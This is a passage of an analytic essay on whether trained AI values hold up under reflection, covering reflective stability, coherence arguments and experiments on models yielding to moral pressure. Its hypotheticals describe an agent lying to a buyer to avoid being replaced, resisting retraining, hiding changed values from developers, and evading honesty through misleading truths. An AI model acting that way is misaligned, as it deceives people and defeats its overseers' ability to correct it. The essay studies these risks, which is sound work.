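Researchers were already trying to measure this danger in 2024. An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it pursues the goals its developers intended. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) call alignment reflectively stable if the system would keep those goals even when it could modify itself. Unreflective alignment lacks this guarantee, so a system that behaves well might stop if it looked closely at its own values. Stability is a matter of degree, since a system might keep its good behaviour through hours of self-examination or lose it after a single awkward question.

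The usual training method at the time, in which people rated a model's answers and the model learned to produce answers they preferred, did not aim at reflective stability. Many researchers hoped they would not need reflective stability, at least until AI systems were good enough to take over the remaining alignment work.

Lucassen and colleagues doubted this because long tasks require an agent to reconsider its approach. Someone trying and failing to factor a quadratic equation should at some point give up and use the formula. Ideally she would switch as soon as reconsidering the problem would lead her to choose a different method. An agent that had learned to do this very generally would do it at every level of its plans, including the level at which it does what its developers want. If reconsidering that would change its behaviour, the agent would reconsider it and become misaligned.

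The argument supports the premise that capable systems will examine themselves, but it assumes without explanation that they would then reject the alignment in question. People also seem to be selective about what they step back to examine. A man who gives up on a stuck jar lid after ten seconds can spend 20 years in a career without asking whether he wants it.

One of their experiments comes closer to testing what happens after examination. They repeatedly asked two models, GPT-3.5-turbo and the more capable GPT-4, to choose between two cards from the game Dominion. Sometimes a model's preferences went in a circle: it preferred card A to card B, B to C, and C to A. When the researchers pointed out a circle and asked whether the model wanted to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

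Lucassen and colleagues call their results very preliminary, and both models are now old. The result is also little evidence of what a model would do with dispositions it cannot explain. Circular preferences are a kind of contradiction, which gives the model a reason to change something. A model that makes its card rankings consistent might still keep a disposition it cannot explain if that disposition conflicts with nothing else it wants.

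### Selling a van that has been in a crash

Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to sell its old delivery vans for as much as it can get. Training has disposed the agent not to deceive people. A buyer asks whether one of the vans has ever been in a crash. It has, but the repair was good and there is no record of it, and the firm would get another £2,000 if the agent said no. Whether the agent would stay honest after reflection depends on how honesty fits into its decisions.

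The agent may be honest only as a rule of thumb for getting good prices, because lies tend to come out and customers then go elsewhere. Because it knows exactly what the rule is for, it can check whether the rule works in a particular case and drop it if it doesn't, as with curiosity. If the buyer is about to leave the country and will never find out, the agent can make more money by lying. It might still keep the rule if it knew that its calculations were sometimes wrong and that a ruined reputation would cost far more than £2,000, but its honesty would then be only as reliable as those calculations.

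Training the agent not to think about deception may not help much either. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Soares argues that if deceiving people would serve an AI system's objectives, that is a fact about the world and not a property of the system's thoughts. The £2,000 is still available however the developers adjust the agent, and the agent they have built is good at noticing such opportunities.

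Alternatively, the agent may value people not being deceived as an end in itself. It may be unable to explain why, but it no more needs an explanation than the cheesecake baker does. If it removed the value, it would probably deceive more people, which it doesn't want, so it has a reason to keep the value.

In this case the agent keeps its value but may stop behaving safely. Suppose the firm will replace the agent with a less scrupulous one unless it meets this month's sales target. By lying to this buyer, the agent can keep its job and prevent dozens of lies by its successor. An agent that wants to minimise deception overall will tell the lie. For the same reason, it might resist developers who wanted to retrain it.

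Finally, honesty may be a constraint on what the agent does. Before it says anything, it checks whether the statement would deceive the buyer, and if so, it doesn't make it. As the developers wanted, it refuses to lie about the crash even though a worse agent will take over and tell dozens of lies.

But a constraint, unlike a final value, doesn't give the agent a reason to keep it. Deleting a rule against lying to buyers isn't lying to a buyer, so the rule doesn't forbid it, and without the rule the agent would get better prices. The constraint is secure only if it also covers changes the agent makes to itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, raises a similar problem in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). An AI system that is averse to lying might build a second system to lie for it. He thinks developers who had managed to train a system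 not to resist shutdown could plausibly train it not to do this either.

### Whether constraints are incoherent

Some writers doubt that a very capable system would have constraints at all. Yudkowsky is a leading proponent of coherence arguments, which can be illustrated by a woman who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. She will pay a few pence to swap juice for coffee, a few more to swap coffee for tea, and a few more to swap tea for juice, and end up with her original drink and less money. According to these arguments, a powerful AI system would avoid such losses by acting as if it were maximising a single, consistent measure of how good outcomes are. Constraints don't seem to fit this description, because an agent that won't lie now, even to prevent itself from telling five lies later, isn't minimising the number of lies, even its own.

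Carlsmith replies that such an agent need not have circular preferences. At noon, it may rank its options consistently, with a heavy penalty for lying at noon. At one o'clock, it again ranks them consistently, but the penalty is now for lying at one o'clock. Its goal changes over time, and nothing in the theorems behind the coherence arguments rules this out. He also doubts that the theorems alone imply anything about how a real system will behave.

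Even if constraints exposed an agent to some losses, the losses might be too small to matter. Carlsmith says that someone who wants to be more successful would often do better to go to the gym or take a class in public speaking than to make her preferences perfectly consistent. The same may be true of an AI system deciding how to improve itself.

This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but Carlsmith concedes a more ordinary problem. People will want some AI systems to pursue goals over months or years, and constraints get in the way of goals. An agent that can't break the law, for example, will find it harder to make money wherever lawbreaking would go unpunished. The pressure on the constraint increases as the agent pursues its goal harder.

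The agent may look for a way around the constraint. When the buyer asks about the crash, the van agent could truthfully reply that the van passed its inspection last week, leaving the buyer to believe that it has never been in a crash. If the constraint also rules out misleading truths, the agent has an incentive to interpret "misleading" narrowly. In such cases, the agent keeps to the letter of its disposition rather than abandoning it, but the developers still lose the behaviour they wanted.

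A large enough reward may also outweigh the constraint. But if the constraint were absolute, the agent would do anything to avoid the slightest chance of deceiving someone, and might avoid even ordinary statements, such as a description of a van. Carlsmith therefore prefers constraints with a large but limited weight, and accepts that developers will have to get the balance right.

He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, partly because he thinks a constraint works like a filter. The agent only has to reject dishonest options and choose among the rest, rather than find the most honest thing it could say. A system with a slightly odd idea of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", could still reject the options that matter, just as image software can recognise cats reliably without seeing them as people do. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on such systems once they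 are more intelligent than people.

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, applies the same standard to reflection. A system's starting values and its way of reflecting on them don't have to match a person's, as long as together they lead to safe behaviour in the situations that actually arise. As a possible failure, he mentions a system committed to honesty that reflects, decides honesty is misguided or outweighed, and starts deceiving people. Deciding that honesty is outweighed means finding a competing reason. Deciding that it is misguided could include failing to find a justification for it, but he doesn't say that it does.

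Carlsmith's concession suggests a better third premise, that an agent tends to give up or work around a disposition that keeps getting in the way of something it cares about more. This is much more plausible than the original premise, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent can explain the disposition. People behave this way too. The sister with the grave in her field, for example, might sell to the developer if the offer were high enough.

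### How AI systems differ from people

If people often keep values they can't explain, AI systems might do the same. But AI systems differ from people in several ways, and most of these differences could make trained values either more or less likely to last.

A student who decided she had no grounds for condemning Julie and Mark would probably still feel disgusted the next morning, so some of the persistence in the experiments may come from people's inability to delete a feeling. An AI system might not have that limitation, since it could alter its own weights, leave itself a note in long-term memory, or influence the training of its successor. But a system that can edit itself can also protect its values. A person in 1973 couldn't fix her opinion of homosexuality in place for the next 40 years, whereas an AI system might be able to do something like that. Herd thinks a system that noticed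 that its goals could change would have a reason to stabilise them. He once hoped this would preserve good behaviour by default, but he now expects the system to examine its goals first and perhaps reinterpret them.

Modifying an AI can also undermine its values without any reflection on its part. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) suggest in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* that an aligned system will generally, though not always, become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers select each time for good results on the same imperfect tests. When this happens, the system loses its trained values whether or not it could have justified them.

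Emotional attachment is another difference. Herd observes that a kind ten-year-old is unlikely to be a sadist at 20, because the brain mechanisms behind empathy and social reward keep working while the child learns and reasons. He argues that language models lack these mechanisms and are therefore freer to reason themselves into a new view of their goals. This matters because feeling may be what kept the dumbfounded students' judgments in place after their arguments had failed. But feelings also lead people to abandon their values. A man who falls in love with his friend's wife may start to find flaws in the case for loyalty. A system without such feelings would have fewer such temptations, though a strong enough goal could have the same effect.

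People also worry about what others will think. A student who told the interviewer that incest was fine might have wondered what he thought of her, and her friends would probably have judged her more harshly. An AI system that changes its view of honesty halfway through a task has no friends to judge it, but its developers can retrain or withdraw it. This gives a system with goals of its own a reason to hide the change.

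Outside pressure can also preserve a behaviour. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how the behaviour of today's models could carry over into later ones. Companies train new models partly on text that older models produced, and experiments suggest that this can pass on an older model's tendencies even when researchers filter out the obvious examples. Other businesses build software that relies on a model refusing certain requests. Users complain when a familiar model changes, and the public might object if a company dropped a standard people had come to expect. A disposition could therefore persist even if one model reflected on it and abandoned it, because people and companies would keep restoring it. Forethought considers this a mixed blessing, since rules that suit today's models may work badly for more powerful ones.

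The biggest difference may be how much there is to lose by keeping the value. A student loses nothing by condemning Julie and Mark, but honesty could cost the van agent £2,000 every time a buyer asks an awkward question. The human evidence is therefore weakest where AI developers most need it. However, developers can reduce the potential loss. Carlsmith suggests giving only short-term goals to many systems, such as those that monitor other systems for suspicious behaviour, and limiting a system's opportunities to gain by breaking its constraints.

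Training on human writing is probably the best reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to evolution, which failed to make people care about spreading their genes above all else. Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't have given people that goal directly, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models learn early in training what honesty is, so honesty itself is more likely to shape their goals. He accepts that a system can understand honesty without caring about it.

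Human writing also shows people's attitudes to values they can't justify. People in novels, letters and online arguments often insist that some things are just wrong, while philosophers often demand reasons. A model could learn either attitude, so whether it treats a missing reason as a problem may itself be a disposition it picked up in training.

### What a human counterexample can refute

The third premise is that every agent who looks for a reason for a disposition and finds none gives it up, so a single real exception refutes it. The best candidates are the 11 people in the surveys by McHugh and colleagues who counted as dumbfounded even under Royzman's criteria. If even one of them also had no tacit reason, the premise is false.

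A defender of the premise could answer that these people hadn't reflected for long enough, which is a fair objection to a short online survey. But she then has to say how much reflection would be enough. If she defines it as however much it takes for people to give up the judgment, no evidence could count against the premise.

She could also retreat to the claim that AI systems built by current methods will probably lose dispositions they can't explain. Students who keep values they can't justify don't refute this claim, however many of them there are. It allows for exceptions, just as a bird can probably fly even though penguins can't. The students also aren't a sample of AI systems. They are evidence about AI systems only to the extent that the two are alike in what makes a value last, and the differences in what they stand to lose and in their attachment to their values give good reason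 to doubt that they are.

A few exceptions to the claim would also not be enough for safety. Suppose an agent questions its honesty once per long task and gives it up once in 10,000 times. Although that would be an impressive record for a person, a company running 50,000 such tasks a day would see about five failures daily, and Herd notes that a single one might be enough if the agent could remember its conclusion. Developers need to know how often their own systems abandon their dispositions, and they can learn this only by questioning those systems.

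## What language models do when their values are questioned

A researcher could run Haidt's interview on a language model in an afternoon, but the transcript would be hard to interpret because a model can produce a fluent answer to any question, including why it gave its last answer. The researcher has to account for this when designing a test of whether the model keeps a value it can't justify.

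### What a dumbfounding test would need

Before challenging a model's moral judgment, a researcher needs to know that the judgment doesn't depend on how the question was phrased. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), superficial edits to everyday moral dilemmas changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts. If a verdict changes that easily, the researcher can't attribute a later change to an argument. The researcher should ask the question many times, in separate conversations and different words, and use only the cases where the answer stays the same.

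The next step is to refute the model's reasons. In the online surveys by McHugh and colleagues, people said after each counterargument whether they still thought the act was wrong and whether they had a reason, and they could answer "unsure". A model needs the same explicit chance to say that it has no reason, because otherwise it can keep producing new ones as long as it is asked. The counterarguments have to address the reasons the model gives, so they can't come from a fixed list.

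In a test for moral dumbfounding, the researcher's counterarguments have to change what the model accepts, not just what it says. The students Royzman and colleagues interviewed withdrew reasons they still believed, and a model trained to please its users may do this more readily. So the researcher should ask at the end whether the model believes the act was harmless.

Checking for tacit reasons is easier with a model than with a person. A researcher can change one detail of a story at a time and test the same model on thousands of versions, without earlier versions affecting its later answers. But the stories shouldn't make it obvious which facts are morally relevant. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2025 experiment by Kilov and colleagues in which models generally did better than non-experts on standard ethical stories. When the researchers buried the morally relevant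 facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people.

Finally, the test has to measure behaviour. The researcher could make two copies of the agent that sells used vans, question only one of them for an hour about why it is honest, and then have both deal with the buyer who asks about the crash. If the questioned copy lies more often, questioning has weakened its honesty, whatever it said when questioned. Some copies should also hear good arguments and others bad ones, because a model that responds to both in the same way isn't evaluating the arguments.

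Nobody appears to have published a test with all these parts, though several experiments include one or two of them.

### Taboo stories for chatbots

Bonnay and Enguehard (2024), in *The moral reasoning of LLMs*, used a method close to the interview format. They gave GPT-4 seven stories, most of them from the research on dumbfounding, and asked it to rate how wrong each act was from 0 to 100 and to justify the rating. They then offered one argument against the rating and asked again.

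GPT-4 gave a rating of 95 to the man who has sex with a dead chicken before eating it. It cited taboos, disrespect for the animal and the risk of food poisoning. The researchers replied that the behaviour was gross but harmed nobody. GPT-4 called this a fair point and lowered its rating to 89, but still listed disrespect and food poisoning. It was not dumbfounded, because the researchers had refuted only one of its reasons.

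Bonnay and Enguehard also had GPT-4 act as a sociologist and guess the rating that went with each of its own justifications. Its guesses correlated closely with the real ratings, which they took as evidence that its judgments and justifications are coherent. This is a weak test of whether the reasons produced the judgment, because a reason made up after the verdict would pass just as easily if it sounded severe enough. The revised justification for the chicken story includes the words "I maintain a very high score", so anyone could guess the rating from it.

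A later study, *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, put similar stories to GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people do. Their verdicts tracked their ratings of how bothersome an act was, not how harmful it was, which is the pattern Haidt found among Americans and Brazilians in 1993. The models presumably learned this pattern from human writing, and it doesn't show that anything like disgust produces their verdicts.

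The study also tested GPT-5's behaviour as an agent. The model consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped when a user asked it to arrange them. It always refused in a comparison case where the user openly intended harm.

This shows that a model's verdict on an act doesn't reliably predict whether it will help with it. But GPT-5 may not have been inconsistent. A vet might think it wrong to eat a family dog and still tell the owners how to store the meat safely, because it is their dog and their decision. The experiment also doesn't show a model giving up a value under questioning, since nobody challenged GPT-5's reasons before asking for its help.

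### Giving way and holding on

Suppose a model says a doctor was wrong to hide a diagnosis from a patient. If a user replies that most doctors would do the same, the model has little reason to change its verdict, because most doctors could be mistaken. If another user adds that the patient had asked in writing not to be told, the model has good reason to reconsider. Anyone can talk a model out of its judgment if it changes its verdict for both users. A model that changes its verdict for neither may not have taken in what it was told, so neither model has reflected in any useful sense.

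Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models for the first failure, collecting 972,000 answers. Each question had two possible answers, and the benchmark counted one as correct. After a model answered, the researchers asked again, adding a claim that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. This nudge was helpful if it supported the benchmark's answer and misleading if it supported the other one.

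On factual questions, helpful nudges corrected 40% of the models' wrong answers, and misleading nudges overturned 32% of their right ones. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models answering moral questions respond equally to helpful and misleading pressure.

That conclusion is too strong, because the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time before any nudge, which is about chance. GPT-4o, the strongest on the factual questions, matched it 48.6% of the time. Both kinds of nudge in this comparison push against the answer the model has just given. If the benchmark's labels are unrelated to the model's moral views, they sort its answers into "right" and "wrong" roughly at random, and the model should change its answer equally often in both groups. The result may therefore reflect a mismatch between the models and the benchmark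 more than an inability to tell good pressure from bad.

There is stronger evidence that models give up moral answers easily. In the seven models whose confidence the researchers could measure, misleading nudges overturned 41% of highly confident moral answers and 19% of highly confident factual ones. Models also differed widely. With the strongest nudges, GPT-4o gave up 13% of its "right" moral answers, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini gave up 68%.

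The models gave way more often when asked to reason before answering. On moral questions, the share of answers that misleading nudges overturned rose from 37% to 51%, and the share that helpful nudges corrected rose by the same amount. Kim and Flanigan examined 500 cases in which a model had reasoned and then followed a misleading nudge. In about four-fifths of the moral cases, the nudge had shaped the reasoning, so the model was arguing for a conclusion it had been given, rather like people in a choice-blindness experiment. Telling models to ignore what others think reduced the rates of both overturned and corrected answers to about 17%.

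These models are now old, and current ones may be steadier. The nudges contained no arguments, so even a model that always gave way to them would only have been deferring to a crowd, not examining its judgment and finding it unsupported. That deference is a problem for developers, but it isn't evidence for the premise that an agent gives up whatever it can't justify.

The opposite result, in which models rarely change their answers, is just as hard to interpret. The Effective Altruism Forum post *do language models have consistent moral views* tested three models on ten dilemmas from philosophy, three times each, and then presented a strong argument for the opposite answer. Only 11 of the 90 answers changed, none of them from Mistral Large. Llama 3.1 first said that an envoy may deceive a wounded veteran to end a war, but abandoned that view after an argument about the man's dignity. Qwen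 2.5 reversed its view of whether a reckless driver deserves a harsher judgment if he happens to kill someone.

The writer notes that a model may hold its position because it is less inclined to agree with new input. Ruling that out would require testing weak arguments as well as strong ones. The changes were concentrated in a few dilemmas, which suggests that some arguments worked and others didn't, but one argument per dilemma is too few to tell.

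Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that models' answers on subjective matters "swing" when a question is repeated, yet keep returning to the same positions and resist correction, which the paper calls "rigidity". The researchers put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and found that the leading ones cluster around a narrow, idealised set of values. Some values changed when the researchers changed the written instructions, while others needed further training to change.

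Their opening illustration of the two tendencies is less convincing because it comes from a task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict emojis. A model that keeps choosing the wrong emoji is repeating a mistake, not defending a value. Still, a model could plausibly have both tendencies, in which case it could appear either easily swayed or immovable in any one conversation.

### Reasons that don't match choices

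If a model's reasons have little to do with its choices, refuting the reasons won't change the choices much. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz's, and collected more than 600 answers. Another model sorted the justifications into Kohlberg's six stages. The top two stages, which appeal to abstract principles such as rights and human dignity, accounted for 86% of the models' answers. The researchers put the human figure at about 20%.

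Some models gave these lofty justifications for choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages, where people defer to rules and others' expectations. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught models to talk like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way, and they call this "moral ventriloquism".

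The models' justifications look formulaic, since they hardly varied between quite different dilemmas. It is harder to show that their choices didn't match their justifications. Kohlberg classified people by how they reasoned about Heinz, not by whether they thought he should steal the drug, and people at any stage could give either answer, so it is doubtful that a choice can belong to a stage. Most models' choices and justifications broadly matched, and the models only stated their choices without acting on them.

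Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the values a model selected with the advice it wrote, instead of using Kohlberg's stages. They wrote 4,941 situations in which someone wants advice. The model first selected which of ten broad values, such as security or achievement, good advice should encourage. It then wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of reasoning. For example, a model might select security for a woman thinking of leaving a steady job, then write advice urging her to resign.

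Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences were coherent. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome, ordered from least to most desirable. A ladder might run from a village whose water is rarely safe to drink to one whose water always is. The models then chose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers a village with fairly safe water to a new museum, for example, should still prefer the village when its water is safer. A comparison passed only if the model never became less likely to choose the village as its water improved.

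The table shows how reasoning affected the results of both studies. The first four rows give the match between stated values and advice, where 1 is a perfect match and random answers score about 0.3. The last three give the share of comparisons that passed the ladder test.

| Test | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated values and advice | GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
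| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Ladders | GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| | GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning weakened the connection between stated values and advice in three of four models, but it made preferences more orderly in all three versions of GPT-5.4. These results don't conflict, because the studies measured different things. The age of the models may also matter, since Gemini-3-Flash, the exception in the first study, was the newest of the four.

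Rakshit and colleagues treat the weaker match as a failure, and "pseudo-deliberation" refers to reasoning that looks principled but doesn't govern what the model does. A more charitable reading is that the model stated its values before reasoning about the case, so a departure from them might mean that the reasoning changed its answer. But GPT-4o's reasoning often included values such as power and achievement that were then missing from its advice. This counts against the charitable reading, because it shows that the advice wasn't closely following the reasoning either.

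The ladder test is strict, because a model can fail a comparison by reversing one answer in 20. But GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched on, failed 41% of comparisons, which is too many to dismiss as slips. These failures also make it harder to test whether a model's values survive reflection. A model that changed a preference after noticing such a reversal might only be correcting a contradiction, as GPT-4 did with its card rankings.

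### Models that rewrite their own instructions

All these experiments leave the model unchanged. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let models rewrite their own system prompts, the written instructions that a model reads before a conversation begins. He ran 54 experiments with six models. In each experiment, the model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted or discarded the draft. It could repeat this until it declared that no more changes were needed. Depending on the experiment, Stroganov told the model to make itself better, make itself happier, or do whatever it liked.

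Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared among the values in most runs of every model, usually from the first draft. None of the models' values favoured deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power. In one run, GPT-4o kept the same core vocabulary through 101 versions.

The prompts were not fully stable across versions. Stroganov tracked words connected with honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of these groups disappeared after appearing in an earlier version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost the helpfulness and uncertainty groups when it cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

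But the model had not rejected them. It explained that values produce behaviour and that instructions for carrying them out are "overhead", and in its own tests the short prompt worked as well as a longer one. The same difficulty arises with safety. The Claude models treated it as a rule to follow and rarely as something to value, and Sonnet didn't name it as a value in any of its nine runs. These results don't show whether the Claude models would have behaved less safely than the models that did name it.

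Stroganov says he measured the wording of the prompts, not what the models did, and one of his checks shows how much the two can differ. He took 20 of the changes GPT-4o had made to its prompt while trying to improve itself, and had it answer the same question with the prompt from before and after each change. When GPT-4o judged the answers without knowing which was which, it did not reliably prefer either one in any of the 20 pairs. If a prompt can change completely without visibly affecting the answers, a prompt that keeps the word "honesty" is poor evidence that the model stays honest. Each model also had only three runs under each instruction.

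A more basic limitation is that rewriting a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the same trained system wrote every version. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt, each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than those of any other model. If a value keeps appearing across rewrites, that suggests the model started with it, but doesn't show what the model would do if it could change the value itself.

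Both Claude models stopped revising the prompt in every run, usually after a few versions, and Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 72% of its drafts. It stopped because it had found no evidence of a problem, not because it had justified everything in the prompt. This resembles the norm that a rational person may keep a value until she has a positive reason to doubt it. But nobody had asked the model to justify its values, and leaving a paragraph unedited matters much less than keeping a commitment under attack.

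In one of the test conversations that involved a challenge, Claude Opus played a user who asked a copy of Opus about secretly recording a colleague who takes credit for other people's ideas. The copy warned about the law, the damage to the user's reputation and the chance that a recording wouldn't help. The user replied that recording was legal where he lived and that the copy seemed too cautious. The copy dropped the legal objection, kept some of the others, and said it had probably been too cautious. It was right to drop the legal objection, since it had learned a relevant fact. But it may have softened the rest because the user complained, and we can't separate the effect of the complaint from the effect of the fact with only one conversation.

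### Training on rules and training on reasons

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, is a long document that mostly gives reasons. It replaced a list of separate principles. For instance, it explains that Claude should not undermine human oversight for now because training is imperfect, and a model could have flawed values or mistaken beliefs without realising it. Anthropic hopes that Claude will agree with these reasons and regard the values as its own.

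The constitution also sets a few firm rules for cases where a mistake would be catastrophic, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass killing. Claude is supposed to keep these rules even when it can't immediately answer an argument for breaking them. It may call the argument interesting and still refuse. Similarly, the document gives reasons for supporting human oversight, but Claude's commitment to it isn't supposed to depend on accepting those reasons.

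Anthropic is therefore asking for something close to what Haidt's students did when they ran out of replies and went on condemning the siblings. This is sensible in these cases, because failing to answer an argument against such a rule is weak evidence that the rule is wrong. Someone who hears a clever argument for helping with a biological weapon should conclude that it probably contains a mistake, or that the person making it has bad intentions, even if she can't find the flaw. A model that holds to such a rule whatever anyone says may be working as intended, so its rigidity isn't a failure here, as it would be in the case of the doctor and the patient.

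A document that sets out a model's intended values can't show how firmly training instils them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama and Qwen models through training and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. The first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, quickly set the model's positions. One Llama model became much more likely to answer neutrally about immigration after training on real conversations between people and a chatbot, but more supportive of immigration after training on a set of artificial exercises instead.

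The next stage, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, usually changed these positions much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard data mostly expressed the same values. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer differ in their values, the same stage could change the model's positions. A value may therefore last only because nothing has seriously challenged it, as may also be true of people's judgments about incest.

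Bhatia and colleagues did not compare rules with reasons. Some indirect evidence suggests that reasons help. Kasat and colleagues cite work by An and Du, who found that training on structured moral reasoning can help a model handle cases unlike those it was trained on. This is useful because a bare rule gives little guidance in situations its author didn't foresee. But applying a value to new cases is different from keeping it when someone attacks the reasons for it.

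*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives reason for caution about treating a model's consistency as a sign of good moral judgment. The researchers trained a model to argue about dilemmas and rewarded it for the quality of its arguments. They used a logic program to check that the duties in each dilemma really conflicted, so that the model couldn't earn the reward with an easy compromise. On new dilemmas, the trained model changed its answer about half as often when the researchers presented the options differently. But it was as likely as before to tell users what they wanted to hear, it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, and its moral judgments became less accurate.

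This doesn't show that Anthropic's approach fails, because rewarding good arguments isn't the same as explaining a rule. A direct test would need a disposition that the model initially had no reason for. Researchers could create one through training, whereas Haidt couldn't choose what his students had grown up believing. For example, they could train copies of one model never to suggest the name Arthur for a pet. Some copies would learn only the rule, while others would also learn a reason, perhaps that the name upsets a particular customer. The researchers would then tell all the copies, truthfully within the experiment, that the customer had changed his mind, question them about the rule, and let them name some pets.

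The copies with the reason should now drop the rule if their behaviour depended on that reason, and they would be right to. The copies with only the rule had no reason to refute. If these copies acknowledged that they couldn't explain the rule but still avoided Arthur, that would be the closest thing yet to dumbfounding in an AI system. If they started suggesting Arthur once questioning had shown that they had no reason to avoid it, while unquestioned copies still avoided it, that would be the first good evidence that an AI system gives up a rule it can't explain.
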